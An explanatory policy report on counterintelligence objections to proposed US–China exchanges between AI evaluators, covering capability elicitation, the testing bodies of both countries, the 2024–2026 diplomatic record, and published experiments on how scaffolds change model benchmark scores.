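# Counterintelligence objections to US technical exchanges with Chinese AI evaluators

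## What AI evaluators would exchange, and where official US–China talks stand

Several governments now run bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or explaining how to grow a pathogen. The United States has one, and China has a looser network of institutions that fills part of the same role. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare their testing methods. That would be a technical exchange, in which specialists from two governments' bodies compare methods through a meeting or working channel.

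Some US officials and analysts object to technical exchanges with Chinese AI evaluators on counterintelligence grounds. They fear that the meetings would help China identify Americans worth recruiting, learn which dangers Washington worries about most, and get better at drawing out what models can do. They also fear that the Chinese participants would answer to the state. Others reply that the United States could learn as much or more, and that earlier exchanges with Moscow and Beijing show how to limit the losses. How serious these concerns are depends on what the evaluators would share, which is easier to see after breaking an evaluation into its parts.

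### How an evaluation works

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Suppose a railway company wants to know whether a chatbot can plan journeys with several changes of train. Its testers write a task set of 200 journey requests, with correct answers worked out from the timetable. A program scores each response by checking that every train exists and that the passenger has time to change. When the testers simply ask the model, it gets 40% of the journeys right. When they let it search the timetable, show it a few worked examples and rewrite the instructions, it gets 75%. This second stage is capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. The company decided before testing that it would use the chatbot at the ticket desk only if it scored above a threshold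 of 90%.

For dangerous abilities, the threshold works in the opposite direction, and a developer whose model scores above it should add safeguards or hold back a release. Weak elicitation is then a serious problem because it makes a model look safer than it is. A team that stopped at 40% would report a model well short of the danger level when the model was much closer.

A model's measured success rate depends on how evaluators score repeated attempts. If the model plans a train journey correctly 40% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts is right is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Which figure better reflects the model's ability depends on whether the user can tell a good attempt from a bad one. A user can easily check a train journey against the timetable, but a novice might have no idea which of five answers about a laboratory procedure would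 work. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model on the same tasks and land on opposite sides of a threshold because they score repeated attempts differently. Sampling noise adds further variation. With 200 tasks and a true success rate of 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a score of 87% or 93% would not be surprising.

Testers from the two countries could exchange information at different depths. In talks, each side presents how it works and can keep to what it has already published. A shared protocol goes further. The two sides agree in writing on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how to score its answers, and each then tests its own models at home. To negotiate the protocol, testers have to explain why they chose their own settings, which reveals some know-how but no results. In a joint test, both teams run the same tasks on the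 same model and compare scores. If one team gets 40% and the other 75%, the first will want to know what the second did differently, and the answer transfers elicitation skill directly.

Friendly governments have tested an AI model jointly before. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers compared their results on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that the US company Meta had already released for anyone to download. They kept to mild subjects: general academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The tests were part of the work of an international network of AI safety institutes, to which China does not belong.

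### The other meaning of elicitation

Intelligence services use "elicitation" differently, to mean drawing information from a person through seemingly ordinary conversation. A common trick is to make a deliberate mistake that the other person will want to correct. Over dinner after a workshop, for example, a visitor might remark that a full round of biology tests must take his hosts a couple of months. "Two weeks, if the contractors show up," says the host, who likes to be accurate. The visitor now knows roughly how fast the team works and that its pace depends on contractors, and the host may never realise that he disclosed anything.

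Both meanings of "elicitation" matter in this debate, because a meeting about capability elicitation is also a good setting for conversational elicitation. Capability elicitation is a skill that testers apply to models, and the worry is that it will spread. In conversational elicitation, an intelligence officer, or a scientist briefed by one, draws information out of the tester.

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and blocking foreign intelligence collection and recruitment. It covers conversations over dinner as well as talent spotting, which means identifying people worth recruiting as employees abroad or as intelligence sources. Talent spotting is possible even when the slides contain no secrets, because a list of attendees and some sense of who did the real work, who is underpaid and who is unhappy with the boss would be a useful start.

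### The testing bodies

The natural American participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. When the department renamed it in June 2025, the department told it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities relevant to national security, assess foreign as well as American models, and serve as industry's main government contact for this testing. CAISI's early access to unreleased models came through voluntary agreements, first with the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It can test many Chinese models without an agreement because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In September 2025, it published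 an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without any exchange with a Chinese testing body.

Two other American agencies do more sensitive parts of the work. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the nuclear arsenal and oversees the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 assigned it to test models for nuclear and radiological risks, and gave classified testing of cyber abilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency. The memorandum gave neither agency a veto over the release of a commercial model, but both control secrets. The Energy Department decides which nuclear weapons information is classified, and some of the government's test material is classified as well.

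The US seems unlikely to send NSA staff to compare methods with Chinese testers, but in November 2024 CAISI's predecessor set up a task force on national security testing that included the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. A CAISI tester could therefore go to an unclassified meeting knowing a fair amount about what colleagues elsewhere in government are looking for.

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of institutions, not an agency, and has no legal power over Chinese developers. Its main members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. These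 institutions do the technical work, and their ties to the state vary. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, published a framework for severe AI risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and tested models for several of those risks.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public until its developer has passed a security assessment. Under the technical standard that Chinese authorities issued for these assessments in February 2024, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable. The list of unacceptable content starts with violations of "core socialist values". Compulsory testing in China therefore largely covers what a chatbot may say, while the tests closest to CAISI's, on cyberattacks or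 biological weapons, are run by research institutes that cannot compel anyone. An American delegation would need to meet the regulator to influence how Chinese models reach the market, but would want to meet the institutes to discuss elicitation methods.

### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments began discussing AI before they discussed testing it. President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on government talks in November 2023, and the first session was in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official led China's. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive and said the US had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second round. In Lima in November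 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a political commitment that involves no testing.

Official dialogue resumed only in 2026. At their Beijing summit in May, Xi and President Trump agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. By July the plan was to hold talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, described them as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

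Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend before the September summit and concentrated on a channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Late on 25 September the White House announced that channel and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) China's Foreign Ministry referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted, and also said that another exchange would follow in November. Both governments therefore seem to count something in September as a first meeting, most likely Bessent's weekend session, which was a Treasury negotiation.

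Bessent put testing on the public agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted his prepared remarks, which said the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He listed two other items, keeping human judgment in command of the technology and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, and warned that the two countries' interests and approaches would not always converge. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the Treasury's release, lists the same three items but does not name an agency to conduct the exchanges.

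The phrase "best practices" could cover anything from two delegations reading out documents they had already published to testers working through each other's elicitation methods line by line. The latter exchange would carry far more counterintelligence risk. According to EconoTimes, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested starting cautiously, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust between the governments could hinder even that.

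According to EconoTimes, China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing before release or human authority over decisions among the subjects of the dialogue. Beijing may well be willing to discuss testing, but the main public evidence that the two countries will exchange evaluation methods is one sentence in a speech by the US Treasury secretary, whose department does not test models.

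The Shenzhen summit of 19 November added little on this point. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to a Xinhua report carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account also promised greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is wider than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it too includes no work for testers.

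In September, Trump was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. In Shenzhen, he said that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards were a good thing, but when a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported. A day later, back in Washington, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

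As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a meeting between US and Chinese AI evaluators. Neither government has named a testing body as a participant, published a list of attendees or described any method or result shared between the two sides. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the next exchange and had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would count as a reportable incident.

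The lack of news is some evidence that nothing has happened, because the same two governments publicised a working-level meeting on trade. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that their new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and that China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting within a week. The comparison is limited, because both sides had reasons to advertise progress on tariffs, while either might prefer to keep quiet about a first contact between people who test models for cyberattack skills. The next obvious occasion for news is the fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year, expected in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

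## The four objections and the asymmetric-learning reply, as argued

There is no public record of a meeting between US and Chinese evaluators, so people on both sides of the debate are predicting what one would lead to. Many of the relevant remarks also concern other subjects, such as chip sales, joint research or AI safety talks in general. It helps to write out what each objection assumes and to note what each speaker was talking about.

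### What each objection assumes

The talent-spotting objection is that Chinese participants would learn who does the real work and who is unhappy in it, and that some would pass this on to recruiters. The recruiters would then approach people they could not otherwise have identified, and some of those people would say yes. Recruiters might well have found the same people anyway, because testers publish papers under their own names, speak at conferences and list their employers online. But a few days together can reveal grievances that an author list does not. Court records and statistics on where scientists move can show how often recruitment succeeds and whether it begins at official meetings. No official or analyst seems to have raised this objection publicly about AI evaluators in particular, so for now it extends a general worry about scientific contact with China.

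A second worry is that an exchange would expose American threat priorities, meaning the dangers the government tests for first and the levels at which it becomes alarmed. Suppose American testers want to spend half a day on how models help with one step of growing a pathogen, and ten minutes on the rest of biology. Their Chinese counterparts could infer that Washington sees this step as the main obstacle for an attacker. The inference harms the United States only if it is correct, Beijing did not already know it, and Beijing can do something harmful with it. Some American test plans are public, so it is partly possible to check whether Beijing already knows what Washington tests for. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives a related example from AI safety research in general, which includes evaluation. To estimate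 the damage that AI-assisted hacking could do, researchers may need detailed knowledge of their own country's digital infrastructure, and serious joint work might mean disclosing some of it to a rival.

Some supporters of talks want this exposure. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) argued that talks would succeed if each side learned enough about the other's AI fears, and how it is managing them, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. Both camps therefore expect an exchange to reveal what worries Washington, but they disagree about whether Beijing would then guard its own models against the same danger or conclude that American defences are weak there.

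The objection about capability elicitation is the one most specific to evaluators. It depends on four claims:

1. American testers get more out of models than Chinese testers do.
2. In an exchange, they would reveal some of how they do it.
3. Chinese testers could not soon have got the same knowledge from published work or their own experiments.
4. Whatever raises a model's score in a test also helps someone use or build a more capable model.

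Bucknall and colleagues gave the best-known example of the link between test scores and real use. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now put that instruction in their products' standing prompts. Bucknall and colleagues called elicitation techniques "particularly sensitive" for this reason. They also noted that a numerical test of a dangerous ability lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Experiments can address how much elicitation improves performance and how far behind Chinese testers are.

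The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed a narrower limit for talks about testing. The two sides could discuss how to structure a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave. They should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that developers feed into models.

A November 2026 report on Chinese models, issued by committee chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The finding concerns companies that learn from the models themselves, not testers comparing notes. If it is right, Chinese developers are quick to use American know-how, which supports the objection. But they would also be able to get it without a meeting, which weakens the claim that an exchange would add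 much.

State direction is control by a government or party over who attends an exchange, what they say and what they report back. Objectors reason that Beijing can choose or pressure the Chinese participants, who would then report what they hear to people who have nothing to do with AI safety and hold back whatever Beijing wants hidden. The United States would therefore lose more and learn less than in exchanges with independent scientists. Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, stated the premise in its broadest form in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), saying that "every Chinese national can be pressured" by the party. He was discussing a spying allegation connected with the chip company Nvidia. China's foreign ministry has called the allegation groundless, according to The Straits Times. The premise depends partly on law and partly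 on which institutes answer to which ministries, and both can be checked.

The one official AI session with a known delegation list, held in Geneva in 2024, gives a slightly different picture of state direction. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), reports that the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade. Diplomats are unlikely to pick up elicitation methods, so the US probably lost little in Geneva, but it probably learned little as well.

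Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now researches AI policy, described a related complaint about AI safety talks as a whole. Some hawks think Beijing has little reason to give anything up in direct talks and may welcome long negotiations because they delay change. The two governments may also use the same words differently. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users, or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. Kimmel thought these were fair points, but not reasons to give up on cooperation. He would leave export controls to the economic talks, accept that the two sides will never agree on censorship, and focus on dangers that threaten both countries.

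### Which subjects look safer

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a January 2025 commentary from the research organisation RAND, recommends talking to Chinese specialists but steering towards non-technical subjects. Its main argument for talking is that governments may one day need to cooperate quickly over an AI accident, and specialists who already know each other will find that easier, as Americans and Soviets did over permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

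RAND argued for caution because safety work often improves capabilities too. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can make it politer or more loyal to party ideology, depending on who does the rating. Someone could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. RAND also argued that a country with more controllable AI may use it more boldly, including in its armed forces.

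A natural reply is that China's researchers are good and will discover most of this for themselves. RAND accepted that this is partly true but thought that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

RAND preferred exchanges on risk management frameworks, incident reporting, the running of a safety institute, and "red lines", the thresholds at which a model's abilities should cause more concern. It thought the United States could benefit from China's experience with these measures, perhaps more than it could on technical safety. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some kind of incident reporting, while US policymakers were still discussing how such a system might work.

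That list includes red lines, which RAND counted as non-technical. Discussing them would reveal little about elicitation, but someone worried about threat priorities would consider the level at which Washington becomes alarmed one of the more sensitive things an American tester knows. Which agenda looks safe therefore depends on which objection one takes most seriously. A delegation that follows RAND's advice would reduce the risk of revealing elicitation methods but accept more risk of revealing threat priorities.

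Bucknall and colleagues looked at the subjects more systematically, listing four ways in which cooperation with a rival could go wrong. It could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then applied these risks to four areas of work. They found verification (checking claims such as how much computing power a developer used) and shared protocols less difficult. They found shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, but added that governments need not avoid either one.

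They found that the risks varied across evaluation work. They thought joint work was unlikely to advance AI abilities in general, because tests measure abilities and do not directly improve them. Helping the rival catch up was a real danger when the work involved elicitation techniques. The risk of exposing secrets depended on the subject, since a cyberattack test might require sensitive information and a test for false or biased answers would not. Writing test questions together carried limited risk, but running tests together might mean giving the other side special access to models and testing systems. They suggested starting with problems that are useful to solve and reveal nothing about weapons, such as test questions leaking into a model's training data and inflating its score.

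In Bucknall and colleagues' scheme, Bessent's "best practices" could mean either protocols or evaluations. Protocols looked safe to them because writing one down mostly records what both sides already know, but for the same reason neither side would learn much. They compared risks and left the benefits to future work, so their ranking cannot show whether an exchange would be worthwhile.

### The dispute as a sum

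Asymmetric learning occurs when one side of an exchange learns more than the other, counting only what each side could not have learned otherwise. From Washington's point of view, the dispute is over whether G + S − L is positive, where G is the value of what the United States learns, S is the benefit to the United States of safer Chinese systems, and L is the harm to the United States from what China learns. G and L include only what each country could not have learned otherwise.

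One example of an agenda item is how many attempts, and which tools, testers should give a model in a hacking test before they conclude that it cannot do the task. The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary points.

- If Chinese testers learned everything the Americans know about this from scratch, it would cost the United States 50 points. Chinese testers already have 80% of it, or could get it from published papers, so the exchange costs 10.
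- What the Chinese testers know is worth 20 points to the Americans, who could get half of it by reading Chinese papers and testing Chinese models at home. They gain 10.
- There is a 5% chance that better methods lead a Chinese institute to catch a dangerous ability it would have missed, and to persuade the developer to fix it. That would be worth 100 points to the United States, so the expected benefit is 5.

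The Americans hand over knowledge worth 50 points and receive knowledge worth 20, but the United States still comes out 5 points ahead. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | G | S | L | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Chinese testers could get only 60% of the American know-how elsewhere | 10 | 5 | 20 | −5 |
| Chinese delegates repeat only what they have published | 0 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
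| Chinese institutes cannot get developers to act on their results | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| More controllable Chinese models lead to riskier uses | 10 | −5 | 10 | −5 |

The exchange breaks even when Chinese testers could get 70% of the American know-how elsewhere, and a fairly small change in that share is enough to turn a net gain into a net loss, or the reverse. Someone should find this item acceptable if they believe that American elicitation methods are mostly public or that any competent team would rediscover them, but not if they believe that only a few dozen Americans know the best methods.

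The same figure can account for RAND's argument about a lead of a few months. Suppose a method stays useful for two years and Chinese researchers would have found it in six months anyway. If its value is spread evenly over time, the US gives up a quarter of that value by sharing it. If the field is moving fast and most of the value falls in the first six months, the US gives up much more.

The benefit of safer Chinese systems is the most speculative part of the calculation. The simplest argument for it came from Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, who said in defense of AI dialogue generally that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). Shared interest makes it likely that Chinese testers would use better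 methods for safety, but they also need influence over developers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that Beijing has not clearly empowered any body to evaluate risks from the most advanced AI. It lists eight ministries, agencies and armed services with a stake, including the security ministry and the army, alongside the CnAISDA network. An American could therefore teach a method to a research institute without knowing whether it would first reach the people who decide on a model's release or some other office.

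Some harms and benefits come from holding the meeting at all, whatever is on the agenda. If the visitors learn who is who, that counts toward L regardless of what the slides cover. The benefit RAND argues for, that early contacts make later cooperation possible, doesn't depend on the slides either. This makes a very cautious first meeting hard to judge. If both delegations read out published documents, G and L are close to zero except for what each side learns about the people in the room, and the case for going depends almost entirely on what the contacts might be worth later.

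### The US leads in testing but knows less about China

RAND wrote in January 2025 that the United States "quite clearly leads" China in technical AI safety. If so, China would gain more from an even trade of methods. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that President Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American technological lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel covered by VOA that the United States has an advantage in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought this complicated any talks on cooperation.

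McGuire also wants tighter export controls, but he favours dialogue, which he said could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI. MacCarthy and Schonander cited his view that even tougher controls need not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". So people who worry about Chinese competition can still support talks with Beijing.

However, Washington knows less about Chinese testing than Beijing knows about American testing. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year, according to Concordia AI figures reported by The Korea Times. Washington knows little about what the other five tested, or whether they tested at all.

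Several former US officials see this as the main reason to talk. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), Jeannette Chu, senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". She said talking is how Americans learn where China is going with AI and what has worked or failed there. Without it, she said, the US would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was speaking about government dialogue on AI, not meetings between testers, but testers would be well placed to collect that kind of knowledge.

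Chu expects Americans to come home with useful knowledge of China's weaknesses, just as the objectors expect Chinese visitors to go home with knowledge of America's. Chinese officials can also read her remarks. The Korea Times reported that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Officials who believe this will tell their delegates to be careful, and Americans are likely to learn less the more openly they describe the talks as a source of intelligence.

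There are other reasons to expect a modest return. Tsinghua CISS noted that Beijing has called for substantive technical engagement but has not publicly set out a clear agenda for it. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, pointed to China's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that Beijing would close itself off after a major AI security incident and not share what happened (Trivium China Podcast, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). If she is right, Americans would learn little from their Chinese counterparts after such an incident, when they would most need information.

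Americans can also learn a lot without a meeting, as CAISI did when it tested DeepSeek's models. MacCarthy and Schonander noted in July 2026 that almost all Chinese models are open source. But the strongest American models are closed to Chinese testers. Anthropic left Chinese institutions out of the programme that gave selected organisations early use of its Mythos model to find software flaws, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. As of July, the US government allowed only approved US users to access Mythos 5, the model's more capable successor.

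This makes it less useful for the United States to ask what Chinese models can do, because American testers can find out for themselves. It also means a joint test on a leading American model would give China something it cannot get otherwise. The industry analyst Paul Triolo said Chinese access to such models was "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander wanted it off the agenda.

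But downloading a model does not show Americans which abilities Chinese testers look for, what score would alarm them, or what they have found in unreleased models. The House Homeland Security Committee report supports the idea that something is missing, since it warned that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A Chinese tester might know about some of those differences, but the objection about state direction also raises doubt about whether he could mention them.

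MacCarthy and Schonander proposed "parallel" discussions, an idea they credited to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, to reduce the pressure to trade information. Each side would describe its own testing protocols, red-team methods and safeguards, and neither would make its contribution depend on the other's. Americans would then never have to reveal a method to get one in return. But the Chinese delegation would not have to offer anything either, so it would benefit from mostly listening.

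*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) argued that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September would not change the balance of AI power between the two countries. That seems right for an incident channel, but whether it holds for an exchange of elicitation methods depends on the same disputed estimate of how much Chinese testers could get elsewhere.

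### Kimmel's poll of 13 specialists

In September 2026, Kimmel published the only poll in this debate that asked people with relevant experience to rate possible topics for US–China AI safety talks. Seven of the thirteen respondents were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or in "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts from the two countries. Each respondent rated twelve topics from 1 to 5, both on how likely government talks were to make meaningful progress and on how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

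Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials were much more pessimistic about progress. They rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and using new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The safety specialists were more optimistic on nearly every topic. The topics that ranked highest on feasibility and value combined were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats from AI models, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Kimmel recommended a working group to start with low-cost information sharing and move towards technical cooperation.

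Thirteen responses are weak evidence of what experts in general believe, especially since Kimmel recruited participants through his own professional contacts and referrals rather than at random. People who have spent years in dialogues with China may also view dialogue more favorably than others, such as counterintelligence officers, whom he did not poll as a group.

The groups are also small enough for chance to matter. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the difference between the two groups' averages on a topic has a standard error of about 0.56. The groups would have to differ by roughly 1.2 points on a five-point scale before chance became an unlikely explanation. The same pattern across nearly all twelve topics is only somewhat better evidence, because one respondent who gives high scores throughout can raise a group's average on every topic.

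The former officials' pessimism is still worth taking seriously because they have watched such talks fail. Kimmel's examples include the 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, which neither side could enforce, and the 2023 balloon incident, when the Chinese military did not connect the US defence secretary's call on a crisis line.

Kimmel did not ask what China would learn from each topic, so his results don't directly measure L. The topics that ranked near the top, including biological and chemical threats, are also the ones on which American testers hold the most sensitive knowledge. MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, thought the two countries should be able to exchange red-teaming methods even on these topics. Under Carnegie's limits, they could discuss how to organise a biology red team, how many people it needs and how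 long it should run, but not the specialist biology that makes its questions hard.

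## Experiments on what capability-elicitation skill is worth

The objection about capability elicitation assumes that American testers have a skill that raises scores a lot, that Chinese testers lack it, and that a meeting would pass it on. Researchers have measured the rise in scores many times, and their published methods give some idea of what Chinese testers could learn without a meeting. Nobody seems to have measured what testers learn from talking to one another.

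### Where skill enters a test

The railway chatbot's testers got part of their gain by rewriting the instructions, for example by telling the model to list every change of train before answering.

They could also improve the software around the model, which testers call a scaffold or a harness. A basic scaffold runs a loop in which the model picks an action, such as searching the timetable, sees the result and picks another. A more elaborate scaffold uses one copy of the model to write a plan, a second to carry it out and a third to check the work. The scaffold also has to delete or summarise old material, because a long task produces more text than a model can read at once.

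Testers also set the model's budget, which is how many attempts it gets and how many tokens (words or fragments of words) it may process. If they have the model's weights, or its developer offers a training service, they can also train it further on examples of good journey planning.

A tester can explain most choices about instructions, scaffolds and budgets in a few minutes. Extra training also takes data and computing power, which a tester cannot pass on in conversation.

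### The same model with weak and strong elicitation

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate of how much additional training compute would match the gains from published techniques. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, while any extra training they required typically cost under 1% as much as the original training run. But the researchers ran no experiments of their own, and published techniques tend to be ones that worked, so a typical attempt probably gains less.

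METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how much outside testers could improve a model's performance (METR 2024). It gave several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same 195 tasks, which included programming, web research and estimation. The raw model solved 5% of them, and additional training by OpenAI raised that to 30%. METR's staff then added better tools, reworked the prompts and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, a gain that could be noise. The 25-point gain from OpenAI's training was about three times the testers' 8-point gain. METR warned that it had tried only some of the obvious techniques and lacked full access to the weights, so a better-equipped team might have done more.

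More recent comparisons differ on how much the scaffold matters. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing and reading files, with three attempts at each question. For Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and the gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, but among Anthropic's models they mattered more for the stronger ones. The comparison is imperfect because the simplest scaffold had a different set of tools from the other two and Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off.

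METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found almost no advantage from using coding agents that AI companies had tuned for their own models. A researcher compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with METR's generic scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. When the researcher repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex came out ahead for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times the token budget barely changed its result.

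*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, likewise reports that the choice of scaffold changed the same model's pass rate by at most 8 points. But it changed the number of tokens used per solved task by up to a factor of 40, so the choice would still matter to a tester on a tight budget.

The most dramatic recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. In September 2026, the benchmark's owner published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the model's memory worked differently in the two tests. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness kept its private reasoning between moves and summarised the history when it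 grew long. The two headline scores also came from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks, so it is better to compare them row by row:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

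The gap is 36 points at the maximum reasoning setting and about 80 at the low setting. With the better memory, reasoning effort hardly mattered. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, so a team with less money would have had even more reason to use the adapter. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness because it wants to compare all developers' models through the same minimal interface, whereas someone assessing danger would want to know what the model can do with its best memory.

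OpenAI had already published much the same technique. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and summarised old messages. OpenAI ran that test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later result on games that are not public points the same way.

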